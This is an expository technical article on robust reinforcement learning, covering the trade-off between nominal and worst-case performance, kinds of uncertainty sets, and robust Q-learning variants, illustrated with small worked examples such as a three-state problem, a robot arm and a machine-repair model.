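# Trade-offs between nominal performance and robustness in reinforcement learning agents

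## Nominal performance, worst-case performance and the gap between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring in the most reward over time. The agent usually practises somewhere other than where it will work, such as in a simulator or a model that its designer estimated from old records. This practice environment is a guess about the real one, and an agent that does well when the guess is good can do badly when it is off. The designer can instead train the agent for the worst environment that still seems plausible. That agent will usually earn less when the guess was right and lose less when it was wrong. Both differences have exact definitions and can be worked out by hand in small problems.

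### States, actions and Q-values

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. At every step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action and collects a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probability of each new state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. A policy can be a lookup table with one action per state, but it can also randomise or take account of everything that has happened so far. A reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward loses half its weight in six or seven steps. The return is the weighted sum of the rewards along one run. It varies by chance between runs, so the usual aim is to maximise the expected return.

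The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) use a problem with three states, which are a start, a good state and a bad state. From the start, action 1 leads to the good state with probability $p$ and to the bad state otherwise, and action 2 swaps these probabilities. The agent then goes back to the start, collecting a reward of 1 if it is leaving the good state and 0 if it is leaving the bad one. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that reached the good state every round would have a return of $0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots$, or about 4.74. An agent that reaches it with probability $q$ each round has an expected return of $q$ times that amount. If $p$ is 0.8, the expected return is 3.79 for always taking action 1 and 0.95 for always taking action 2.

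The Q-value of an action in a state is the return to expect from taking that action now and acting well afterwards. At the start of the three-state problem, action 1 has a Q-value of 3.79. Action 2 has a Q-value of 3.25, far above 0.95, because the definition counts one poor choice and then assumes good ones. Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties each of them to the Q-values one step later:

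$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that this action leads to state $s'$. An agent with the right Q-values can choose its actions from these alone, by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

To solve the equation directly, one has to know $P$. Q-learning, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, credit to Watkins in 1989 and to Watkins and Dayan in 1992, uses experience instead. The agent keeps a table of estimates. Each time it takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives $r$ and lands in $s'$, it moves one entry a little way towards what it has just seen:

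$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr].$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the estimate for action 1 at the start is 3. The agent takes that action and lands in the good state, where its best estimate is 4. The bracket is then $0 + 0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the estimate for action 1 rises from 3 to 3.06. If the agent had landed in the bad state, where its best estimate is 3, the estimate for action 1 would have fallen to 2.97.

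The Q-learning update rule contains no transition probabilities. They affect the estimate only through the samples, because the agent reaches the good state with probability $p$ and the estimate settles at the corresponding average. This makes Q-learning easy to use, but it also means that Q-learning optimizes the policy for the environment that supplied the samples. An agent trained in a simulator with $p = 0.8$ learns Q-values for $p = 0.8$, and its table doesn't show how much they would change at $p = 0.3$.

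### Two scores for every policy

The nominal model, $\hat M$, is the designer's best single guess at the rewards and transition probabilities. The uncertainty set, $\mathcal U$, is the collection of models that the designer regards as possible, with the nominal model among them. Write $J(\pi, M)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ when model $M$ is true. Every policy then has two scores, its nominal performance and its worst-case performance:

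$$N(\pi) = J(\pi, \hat M), \qquad W(\pi) = \min_{M \in \mathcal U} J(\pi, M).$$

Researchers often picture an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the model in the set that gives it the lowest expected return. This is a way to compute a lower bound on the policy's expected return across the set, and it doesn't require believing that the environment is hostile. The bound can also have a statistical meaning. An exercise in Grand-Clément's notes shows that if a designer builds the set from data so that it contains the true model with probability 95%, then with at least that probability the robust policy's true expected return is no lower than its worst-case score.

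An ordinary learner, for example an agent that runs standard Q-learning in the nominal model, looks for a policy $\pi_N$ that maximises $N$. A robust learner looks for a policy $\pi_R$ that maximises $W$. Comparing the two policies on each score gives the two quantities that matter most in what follows:

$$\text{price of robustness} = N(\pi_N) - N(\pi_R), \qquad \text{protection} = W(\pi_R) - W(\pi_N).$$

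Neither can be negative, and the reason takes one line each. $\pi_N$ has the highest nominal score of all policies, $\pi_R$ included, so the first difference is at least zero. $\pi_R$ has the highest worst-case score of all policies, $\pi_N$ included, so the second is too. And because the nominal model belongs to the set, no policy's worst-case score can exceed its nominal score. The four numbers therefore always line up:

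$$W(\pi_N) \le W(\pi_R) \le N(\pi_R) \le N(\pi_N).$$

The nominal score a robust policy loses relative to the ordinary policy, plus the worst-case score it gains, never exceeds the gap between the ordinary policy's nominal and worst-case scores. A designer can calculate this gap before training any robust learner. If the gap is small, robust training can improve the worst-case score only slightly.

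The simplest example is a single choice between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 5. The risky action has an expected reward of 6 under the nominal model, but the designer thinks its true expected reward could be anything from 2 to 10.

| Policy | Nominal performance | Worst-case performance |
|---|---|---|
| Take the risky action (ordinary learner) | 6 | 2 |
| Take the safe action (robust learner) | 5 | 5 |

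The ordinary learner takes the risky action because its nominal reward of 6 exceeds the known reward of 5. The robust learner abstains, meaning that it takes the action with the known reward, because the risky action's worst-case reward is only 2. Abstaining lowers nominal performance by $6 - 5 = 1$ and raises worst-case performance by $5 - 2 = 3$. Randomizing between the actions would not help the robust learner, since any probability it puts on the risky action lowers its worst case from 5 towards 2.

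The robust learner in this problem ignores both the nominal payoff of 6 and the best case of 10. If the nominal payoff were 9.9, it would still abstain, giving up 4.9 in nominal performance. The results also depend on the radius of the set, which is how far the range extends on either side of the nominal payoff, here 4. With a radius below 1, the risky action beats 5 even at its worst, so both learners take it, and the nominal loss and the protection are both zero. Once the radius passes 1, the nominal loss jumps to 1 and stays there, while the protection keeps growing as the range widens. A designer can therefore increase the protection figure simply by assuming a wider range, which is a reason to distrust the figure when nobody has justified the set.

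The three-state problem extends the comparison to many steps. The nominal $p$ is still 0.8, and the designer allows for any value from 0.3 to 1. Always taking action 1 scores 3.79 in the nominal model and 1.42 in the worst case, when $p$ is 0.3. A policy that chooses between the actions by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is, so it scores 2.37 under every model. No policy has a better worst case, because the set includes $p = 0.5$, where the two actions are identical and every policy scores 2.37. Compared with always taking action 1, the coin toss scores 1.42 less in the nominal model and 0.95 more in the worst case. It protects against changes in $p$ because a change that hurts one action helps the other, which was not true in the safe-or-risky problem.

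The inequalities above hold for optimal policies, but trained agents may not be optimal. If an experimenter trains both learners and the robust one also scores higher in the nominal model, the most likely explanation is that the ordinary learner stopped too early or that there were too few test runs to average out luck. Stopping too early is easy because, in the analysis by Chen and colleagues, the amount of data Q-learning needs grows roughly with the fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so going from $\gamma = 0.9$ to $0.99$ at the same accuracy multiplies it by about ten thousand. When several policies share the best worst-case score, it is fairest to report the one with the highest nominal score, since otherwise the result overstates how much nominal performance robustness requires giving up.

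*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) simulates a less artificial problem, in which a person decides each period how much to spend and how much to save. Income varies randomly between 1 and 5, with an average of 3.8 in the nominal model. Spending $c$ gives a utility of $-1/c$, so all returns are negative. In the nominal model, the ordinary policy scores −4.941 and the more cautious of two robust policies scores −4.948, a loss of 0.007. Rawat then tests both under a much poorer income distribution, with an average of 2.4. The ordinary policy scores −8.694 and the robust one −8.486, a gain of 0.208 that comes from spending less and building up savings. Rawat chose this distribution by hand and it need not be the worst in the set, so the gain is not quite protection in the sense defined above. A policy designed for exactly this distribution scores −7.606 under it but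 −5.465 in the nominal model. The robust policy therefore achieves about a fifth of that policy's improvement over the ordinary one, with little more than one per cent of its nominal loss. There is no reason to expect such a favourable trade-off in general.

### Chance, ignorance and dislike of variable returns

The range "from 2 to 10" describes the designer's uncertainty about the risky action's expected payoff, not variation in the payoff from one try to the next. Three versions of the choice illustrate the difference. In all of them, the safe action still has a payoff of 5.

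In the first version, the risky action gives a payoff of 2 or 10, depending on the toss of a coin known to be fair. The outcome is random but the model is known, so the uncertainty set contains only that model. The expected payoff is 6, and both learners choose the risky action over the sure 5. Robustness therefore changes neither nominal nor worst-case performance. Randomness alone does not lead a robust learner to choose the sure 5, since it would also choose a fair toss between 0 and 12.

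In the second version, the risky action gives the same reward every time, but the designer knows only that the reward is between 2 and 10. The only uncertainty is about the model, and the robust learner does not take the risky action.

In the third version, the coin is fair again, but the agent dislikes variable returns. One common way to express this dislike is conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst x per cent of outcomes. An agent that averages over the worst half of outcomes values the toss at 2 and abstains, even though it knows the model perfectly.

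Someone who sees an agent abstain cannot tell the second case from the third, and even the arithmetic can be identical. Grand-Clément explains that, for a large family of risk measures, the risk-averse score equals the lowest expected value over some set of altered probabilities. If the score is the average of the worst half of outcomes of a fair coin toss, that set contains every possible bias of the coin. A risk-averse agent that trusts the coin to be fair therefore behaves like a risk-neutral agent that doesn't know the coin's bias and plans for the worst one. Rawat describes a similar equivalence, which Petersen and colleagues proved in 2000, between one popular form of worst-case planning and control with an exponential penalty on bad outcomes.

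The distinction still matters in practice because the cases respond differently to evidence. In the second version, trying the risky action once reveals its payoff for good. In the third, the coin is already known to be fair, so even a thousand tosses change nothing. The three-state problem shows how much evidence can be worth. Suppose $p$ is either 0 or 1 and the designer has no idea which. The best policy that ignores its own history chooses its action by coin toss every round and scores 2.37 at worst. A policy that tosses a coin only for the first action, observes the resulting state and then sticks to whichever action leads to the good state loses only on the first round, and scores 4.29. If $p$ were known to be 0.5, observing the outcomes would not help the agent. So when an agent seems too cautious, it is worth finding out whether the cause is ignorance, which more data can fix, or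 an aversion to variation, which requires a decision about what the agent's objective should be.

### Where the worst-case approach came from

The method and much of its vocabulary come from robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics that looks for decisions that work for every value of the unknown data within some set. Later work on sequential decisions, such as *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), cites Bertsimas and Sim's "The price of robustness" (2004). The sequential version of the problem is older. Grand-Clément dates the first paper on robust Markov decision processes to 1973, when Satia and Lave noticed the similarity to the two-player stochastic games that Shapley had introduced twenty years earlier. The topic became an active field only in the mid-2000s, after papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui appeared in 2005.

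For an arbitrary uncertainty set, finding the worst-case score of even one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast general method for it. The two papers, one by Iyengar and the other by Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed that the computation is manageable for rectangular sets, in which the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. Under that assumption, a worst-case version of the Bellman equation holds, and the step-by-step methods of ordinary planning still work.

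## Choosing what is uncertain and how far it may vary

Before training a robust agent, the designer has to choose an uncertainty set by deciding which quantities may vary, what shape the set has and how large it is. This choice largely determines how much nominal performance is lost to robustness, because it fixes the best worst-case policy and that policy's nominal score. Better training only brings the agent closer to that policy. Most work on uncertainty sets varies the transition probabilities and treats rewards as known, although rewards can also be uncertain and their errors can be correlated across many states.

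A small example is enough to compare the options. A robot arm places a part correctly with nominal probability 0.9, earning a payoff of 10. Otherwise it drops the part 10 centimetres to the side and earns 0. The nominal expected payoff is 9.

### Kinds of uncertainty set

The simplest uncertainty set gives every transition probability an interval. If each probability may differ from its nominal value by up to 0.09, the chance of a drop can rise to 0.19 and the worst-case payoff is 8.1. An engineer can state such a range without any statistics. The worst case is also easy to find, by moving as much probability as the intervals allow from the best next states to the worst.

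With many next states, however, intervals let every probability reach its limit at once, which is unlikely if the errors are independent. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, add a budget for the total deviation, an idea they take from Bertsimas and Sim. For a distribution over 10 next states, the total can be at most $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the limit for a single probability. Unless the designer holds zero probabilities fixed, a limit of 0.09 also lets the adversary assign a probability of 0.09 to a transition that is impossible in the nominal model.

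A Kullback-Leibler ball limits a single number for the whole distribution. If $\hat P$ is the nominal distribution over next states, the ball of radius $\delta$ contains every $P$ with

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P) = \sum_{s'} P(s') \log \frac{P(s')}{\hat P(s')} \le \delta,$$

where the logarithm is natural. Each term compares how likely an outcome is under the two distributions, so the sum is small when data from $P$ would be hard to tell apart from data from $\hat P$. If $\hat P(s')$ is zero and $P(s')$ is not, the sum is infinite. The ball therefore keeps the support of the nominal model, meaning that the adversary can change how often things happen but cannot add new outcomes.

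This suits a designer who trusts the list of outcomes and doubts the frequencies. It is also convenient to compute. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use a known result that replaces the search over all distributions in the ball with a search over one number $\lambda$. If $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, the worst-case expected value is

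$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \Bigl\{ -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P}\bigl[e^{-V(s')/\lambda}\bigr] - \lambda\delta \Bigr\}.$$

The expectation uses only the nominal distribution, so a learner can estimate it from ordinary samples, but those samples may not include rare outcomes. If a disaster has a true probability of 0.001, 500 samples contain no instance of it about 61% of the time. Its estimated probability is then zero, and every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball around the estimate also gives it zero probability, however large the radius.

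A Wasserstein ball can include distributions that allow outcomes the nominal model rules out. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. Suppose the edge of the table is 20 centimetres from the target, and a part that goes over it has a payoff of $-50$ and zero probability under the nominal model. Within a Wasserstein radius of 1 centimetre, the adversary can move the whole 0.1 probability of a drop from 10 centimetres out to 20, because $0.1 \times 10 = 1$. The worst-case payoff falls to $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. With a Kullback-Leibler ball of any radius, the worst-case payoff never falls below 0, because the ball excludes distributions in which the part can go over the edge.

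The Wasserstein distance is a good choice when a simulator may have left something out and nearby outcomes are more plausible than distant ones. To use it, the designer needs a sensible measure of distance between outcomes, which is easy to define for positions on a table but hard for medical diagnoses. Grand-Clément also applies it to a collection of estimated transition models, such as one from each of several factories. The ball then contains every average model the designer could get by shifting the estimates, with a limit on the average shift.

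A designer can also write a finite list of scenarios, each a complete model: the arm as delivered, the arm with a worn gripper, the arm in a cold room. Specialists can discuss and reject the models one at a time, and the parts of each model are consistent with one another. With a list, the agent may also benefit from learning which model it faces. In the three-state problem with $p$ equal to 0 or 1, the agent gained by remembering its first result. If the designer also allows all the values between 0 and 1, remembering no longer improves the worst case, because the adversary can choose $p = 0.5$. However, a list protects only against what somebody thought of. It can also be harder to solve, since the best policy may need a memory even when there are only two models.

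### Setting the radius from data

Instead of guessing the radius, the designer can choose a confidence level, and can then be at least that confident that the robust policy will score no lower than its worst-case score. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues (2019) describe one way to build an uncertainty set from a confidence level, which they credit to Gupta and to Petrik and Russell. The designer starts with a prior over the transition probabilities and updates it with the recorded transitions. The mean of the posterior becomes the nominal model. The radius for each state and action is the smallest one that leaves out no more than a chosen share of the posterior probability. To be 95% confident that every set contains the true transition probabilities, the designer divides the permitted 5% by the number of state-action pairs to get the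 share for each.

Suppose the robot arm has succeeded in all of its 8 trials and the designer began with a uniform prior. The posterior average is 0.9, and the posterior probability that the true success rate is below $x$ is $x^9$. If this is the only uncertain transition, the 95% set extends down to a success rate of 0.72. If it is one of 20, each set may leave out only 0.25% of the posterior probability, and the lower end drops to 0.51. The worst-case payoff then falls from 7.2 to 5.1, even though the data on the arm are the same. More data can offset this drop. After 98 successes in a row, the lower end is 0.94 even at the stricter level.

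A 95% set also often gives more than 95% assurance, and a larger radius than the designer needed, because a policy may do well under many models outside the set. Delage and Mannor (2010) instead optimised the percentile directly, which is the return that a policy reaches with, say, 95% probability given the uncertainty about the model.

Neither approach handles an environment that changes after the data were collected. Derman and colleagues point out that Petrik and Russell's method assumes that one fixed, unknown model generated all the data. Their own agent updates the centre of its uncertainty set as new transitions arrive, but keeps the radius fixed because recomputing it each time would take too much computation.

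### Why rectangular sets are easy to solve

Most of these sets describe one transition at a time, and the designer still has to say how the transitions fit together. The usual answer is a rectangular set, in which the adversary's choice in one place puts no limit on its choices elsewhere. If it chooses separately for each state and action, from a set $\mathcal U_{s,a}$, the worst-case Bellman equation is

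$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal U_{s,a}} \Bigl[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \Bigr].$$

Robust value iteration starts with any guess at the values. For each state and action, it finds the distribution in $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ that gives the lowest expected value. It then takes the best action in each state, updates the values and repeats. Every sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ about 22 sweeps cut the error to a tenth.

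The answer is right because any combination of the adversary's separate choices is itself a model in the set, so some model that the designer considers possible produces the computed score. When the set is not rectangular, the worst choice in one state may be incompatible with the worst choice in another, and the same calculation may then give a score that no model in the set produces. That score is still a valid lower bound, but it can be much too low.

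Grand-Clément proves a converse. If a worst-case Bellman equation of this general kind is to give the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors, the set must be rectangular at least across states once mixtures of its models fill any gaps. Among convex sets, which have no such gaps, only those that are rectangular in this way guarantee a single policy that is best from every starting point. So rectangularity is hard to give up, except in problems with some special structure.

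It also matters whether the adversary chooses once per state or once per action. In the three-state problem, with $p$ between 0.3 and 1, the coin toss protects the agent only because one value of $p$ governs both actions. If the adversary may choose a separate $p$ for each action, it can make action 2 fail every time while action 1 succeeds 30% of the time. With this larger uncertainty set, the coin toss no longer helps, and the best worst-case policy is to always take action 1, which scores 1.42 at worst. This is also the ordinary policy, so the robust agent gives up no nominal performance and gains no protection.

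### Why independent choices make the agent too cautious

More often, the damage is that the agent abstains when it doesn't need to. For example, a trader starts the day at a beach or in a town, with equal probability. The beach stall earns 10 if the day is dry, and the town stall earns 10 if it rains. In either place, the trader can take a wage of 3 instead of opening the stall. The nominal probability of rain is 0.5, but it could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8.

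If the trader always opens the stall, the expected payoff is 5 whatever the probability of rain, because a higher probability lowers the payoff at the beach by as much as it raises the payoff in the town. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose a probability of 0.8 at the beach and 0.2 in the town. Each stall then has a worst-case payoff of 2, so the robust learner takes the wage in both places. It earns 3 instead of 5 under every model that the designer believed possible, and so loses 2 in the real worst case as well as in the nominal case.

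The case for opening depends on averaging over the two starting points. A trader who always starts at the beach faces a worst case of 2 there and is right to take the wage, so a designer who needs a separate guarantee for each starting point has some reason to accept the rectangular answer.

Derman and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a chess player who has several theories about an opponent. A rectangular set makes the player assume the worst theory in each position separately, even when some of those positions could not occur in the same game.

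### Machine repairs and drug doses

Goyal and Grand-Clement tried to reduce this caution by linking the transitions through shared factors. Each factor is a probability distribution over next states, and the transition for each state and action is a fixed mixture of them. The adversary can alter the factors independently, but a change to one affects every transition that uses it.

They tested the idea on a model of a machine that wears out, with eight levels of wear and two repair states. At each step, the agent decides whether to repair the machine. The machine earns 20 per step in the first seven levels and nothing in the eighth, while a normal repair earns 18 and a long one 10. The discount factor is 0.8. They scaled the scores so that the ordinary policy gets 100 in the nominal model. One robust learner used an uncertainty set that is rectangular across states, whose radius is the most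 any single probability may change.

| Radius | Ordinary policy, worst case | Robust policy, worst case | Robust policy, nominal | Price | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.74 | 91.90 | 99.28 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 0.07 | 88.56 | 89.09 | 98.53 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.09 | 85.46 | 86.62 | 97.81 | 2.19 | 1.16 |

At the largest radius, the robust policy gave up about 2.2 points of nominal performance to raise its worst case by 1.2 points. At the smallest, it gave up 4.5 points for each point of improvement in the worst case. When models were drawn at random within the largest radius instead of chosen as the worst case, the robust policy averaged 95.8 over 10,000 models, against 97.6 for the ordinary policy. With the uncertainty set built from 12 shared factors, the two policies were identical at all three radii, so the robust policy neither lost nominal performance nor improved the worst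 case.

A result in Grand-Clément's notes shows that linking the states did not remove the excess caution. When rewards do not depend on the next state, as here, a set with independent factors gives every policy the same worst-case score as its rectangular version, in which each state and action has its own copy of the factors. This is because the same next states are bad from every current state. The worst change to each factor is therefore the same everywhere, so requiring the adversary to make the same change everywhere does not weaken it. The trader's problem is different because rain is bad at the beach and good in the town.

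The difference must therefore come from the size and shape of the two sets. At a radius of 0.09, the rectangular set allows a total deviation of 0.40 in each state, and the adversary can apply all of it to one action. Each factor can deviate by at most 0.28, and a mixture of factors can't exceed that limit.

The results were less one-sided in their second problem, choosing between three drug doses for a patient. At a radius of 0.09, the policy for the rectangular set lost 10.4 points in the nominal model and raised the worst case from 31.5 to 38.7. The policy for the factor set lost less, 7.1 points, but raised the worst case over that set only from 35.6 to 36.6. At 0.05, the factor set again led to the ordinary policy, while the rectangular policy lost 8.5 points in the nominal model and gained 6.3 in the worst case. The nominal loss thus ranged from 0 to 10.4 points for the same patient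 model, depending only on the set.

Designers can also use uncertainty sets in which some states share factors and the rest vary independently. In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Grand-Clément finds that when rewards do not depend on the next state, these sets also give the same worst cases as their rectangular versions, and suggests that it may be easier to use the rectangular ones directly.

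Limiting how often transitions can depart from the nominal model makes more difference. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* studies a model in which the adversary may depart from the nominal transition at most $k$ times in a run. Adding a count of past departures to each state multiplies the number of states by $k+1$, but it lets ordinary step-by-step methods work again. The agent has to know this count, and an agent that sees only the next state usually can't tell a departure from an unlucky outcome of the nominal transition.

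### What too large a radius does

Even for a single transition, too large a radius can make the nominal probabilities irrelevant. For the robot arm without the table edge, the worst-case chance of a drop grows with the Kullback-Leibler radius.

| Radius | Worst-case chance of a drop | Worst-case payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 8 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 0.51 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1.36 | 0.8 | 2 |
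| 2.30 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from the definition. If a drop is certain, the sum has one term, $1 \times \log(1/0.1)$, or about 2.30. Any larger radius gives the same result, since the probability of a drop cannot exceed 1.

Wang and colleagues prove the general version. Let $p$ be the smallest positive transition probability anywhere in the nominal model. Once the radius reaches $\log(1/p)$, the adversary can make any possible outcome certain at every step, and the Bellman equation becomes

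$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \text{ possible}} \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The agent plans for the worst possible path regardless of its probability, so a one-in-ten risk counts the same as a one-in-two risk.

This can produce strange choices. Suppose action A has a payoff of 1 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise, while action B has a payoff of 1.1 with probability 0.5 and 10 otherwise. The nominal expected payoffs are 9.1 for A and 5.55 for B. With a radius of 2.30 or more, the robust learner compares only the worst payoffs, 1 and 1.1, and chooses B. It gives up 3.55 in nominal expected payoff to raise its worst-case payoff by 0.1.

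The collapse begins well before the radius reaches $\log(1/p)$, because each transition collapses once the radius reaches the logarithm of one over the nominal probability of its own worst outcome. At a radius of 1, every transition whose worst outcome has a nominal probability of at least 0.37 has already collapsed. Using one radius for the whole model can therefore allow moderate variation in some states while causing collapse in others.

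Wang and colleagues show that past the threshold, the amount of data a learner needs grows in proportion to $1/p$ and no longer depends on how accurate the answer has to be. This is because the learner only has to see each possible outcome once, so further samples that refine the frequencies don't help.

### Signs of a badly chosen set

The quickest way to check an uncertainty set is to print the model that the adversary chose against the robust policy and show it to someone who knows the environment. If a new machine breaks down overnight in that model, or the chance of rain differs between the beach and the town, the designer probably forgot a constraint.

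The radius can also be checked against existing records. Suppose the arm has dropped 10 parts out of 100. A Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.51 still allows a drop rate of 0.5, even though these records are about $10^{16}$ times more likely at a rate of 0.1. Sampling error can't justify a radius that large. Only an expected change, such as wear in the gripper, could justify it, and a scenario for that change would probably describe it better.

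To detect a collapse, the designer can change the nominal probabilities and solve the problem again. If raising the arm's nominal drop rate from 0.1 to 0.5 changes neither the robust policy nor its worst-case score, the radius is too large for the nominal probabilities to affect the solution.

A robust policy that matches the ordinary one is harder to interpret. The ordinary policy may already have the best worst case, or the uncertainty set may let parameters vary independently when hedging relies on the link between them, as when the two actions in the three-state problem each got their own $p$. Restoring the link and solving again will show which explanation is correct.

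Uncertainty sets can also be too small or have the wrong shape. If the deployed agent encounters a transition that has probability zero under the nominal model, the true model lies outside every Kullback-Leibler ball around the nominal one. Increasing the radius will not help, so the designer has to correct the nominal model or switch to a set that allows such transitions.

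## Training an ordinary and a robust value-based learner

Once the designer has chosen an uncertainty set, the ordinary and the robust learner can share almost everything: the table of Q-values, the learning rate and the practice of taking the action with the highest entry. They differ in the target, the number towards which each update moves an entry. With rewards that may depend on the next state, the two rules are

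$$\text{ordinary:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr],$$

$$\text{robust:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta \min_{P \in \mathcal U_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}\bigl[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr].$$

The symbols are the same as in the Q-learning rule and the worst-case Bellman equation given earlier. The ordinary learner draws $s'$ once from the nominal model. For each distribution $P$ in $\mathcal U_{s,a}$, the robust learner averages the bracketed term over next states, and it keeps the lowest of these averages.

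If the current estimates in the three-state problem are 4 for the good state and 3 for the bad one, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the bracketed term is 3.6 after a good outcome and 2.7 after a bad one. The ordinary target is $0.8 \times 3.6 + 0.2 \times 2.7 = 3.42$. If the success probability can be as low as 0.3, the robust target is $0.3 \times 3.6 + 0.7 \times 2.7 = 2.97$. The worst-case success probability depends on the current estimates in the table. If later updates raised the bad state's estimate above the good state's, it would be 1 instead of 0.3.

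An ordinary learner can replace the average with a single sampled transition, because the errors cancel over many updates. The robust learner can't do this so easily, since a transition drawn at $p = 0.8$ is not a sample of what happens at $p = 0.3$. Building a Kullback-Leibler ball around one observed next state doesn't help either, because the ball contains only the distribution that makes that state certain, so the robust target equals the ordinary one. Every robust variant must therefore either use more than a stream of nominal transitions or be limited to a special kind of uncertainty set.

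### Counting only the worst outcome

The oldest variant does not use transition probabilities. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) presented a counterpart to Q-learning that finds policies with the lowest worst-case total discounted cost. In terms of rewards, each Q-value is the lowest value of the bracket over all next states that can occur. A Kullback-Leibler ball leads to the same equation when its radius is too large.

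A learner can solve that equation without averaging anything. It starts with entries that are certainly too high, computes the ordinary target after each transition, and keeps the smaller number:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\bigl\{\,Q(s,a),\; r(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\bigr\}.$$

Entries can only fall, but they never fall below the correct worst-case values, because every target comes from entries that are still at least as high as those values. The learner needs only an environment that eventually produces every possible transition. It does not need a radius, nominal probabilities or a second simulator.

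The drawback is extreme caution. The first time the robot arm drops a part, its entry goes to 0, and later successes can never raise it. A single faulty sensor reading would have the same permanent effect. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) judged that the worst-case criterion is typically too restrictive.

### When someone else may choose the next action

A milder rule keeps the transition probabilities and doubts only whether the agent will stay in control. In Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, an attacker or a fault takes over with probability $\kappa$ and picks the worst available action. The target becomes

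$$r + \gamma\Bigl[(1-\kappa)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \kappa \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr].$$

Suppose that one step from a cliff the best action is worth 10 and the worst is worth $-90$, while two steps away the best is worth 8 and the worst 6. An ordinary learner prefers the position one step away. A robust learner with $\kappa = 0.1$ values that position at $9 - 9 = 0$ and the other at $7.2 + 0.6 = 7.8$, so it prefers to stay two steps away.

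This learner can train on ordinary transitions from one environment, without any examples of attacks, but it needs a value for $\kappa$. It protects only against the loss of control, so its uncertainty set excludes errors in the probability of slipping on ice. Klima and colleagues describe Gaskett's earlier "β-pessimistic" Q-learning as comparable. Their version is more general because the designer can replace the attacker with another controller, such as one that acts at random to represent a broken part.

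They tried the rule on a grid with puddles, where two learners jointly steer one robot. Each move gives a reward of −1, and a puddle gives −100 and sends the robot back to the start. Ordinary Q-learning found a path of 6 moves. With $\kappa = 0.01$ the path was still 6 moves long but lay further from the puddles, so the added safety did not reduce nominal performance. With $\kappa = 0.1$ the path took 8 moves. The learner trained at 0.1 also outperformed the ordinary learners at true attack rates from 0.025 to 0.2, which suggests that $\kappa$ need not match the true rate exactly. On a simpler cliff problem it did only about as well as SARSA, an ordinary method whose targets include the agent's own exploratory moves. The cliff problem has few safe routes, so a robust learner had less to gain.

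### Learning over a ball of models

For a Wasserstein ball, the minimum runs over infinitely many distributions, but Neufeld and Sester (2022), in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, reduce it to a search over one number. Write $f(s')$ for the bracket in the update rules, $d$ for the distance between next states and $\delta$ for the radius. Then

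$$\min_{P \in \mathcal U_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P}[f(s')] = \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P}\Bigl[\min_{y}\bigl(f(y) + \lambda\, d(s',y)\bigr)\Bigr] - \lambda\delta\Bigr\}.$$

The adversary may replace the sampled next state $s'$ with any other state $y$, but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, the dual variable, for each unit of distance between them. If $\lambda$ is too low, the penalty permits moves that the radius forbids. If it is too high, the last term subtracts too much, so the maximum lies between the two.

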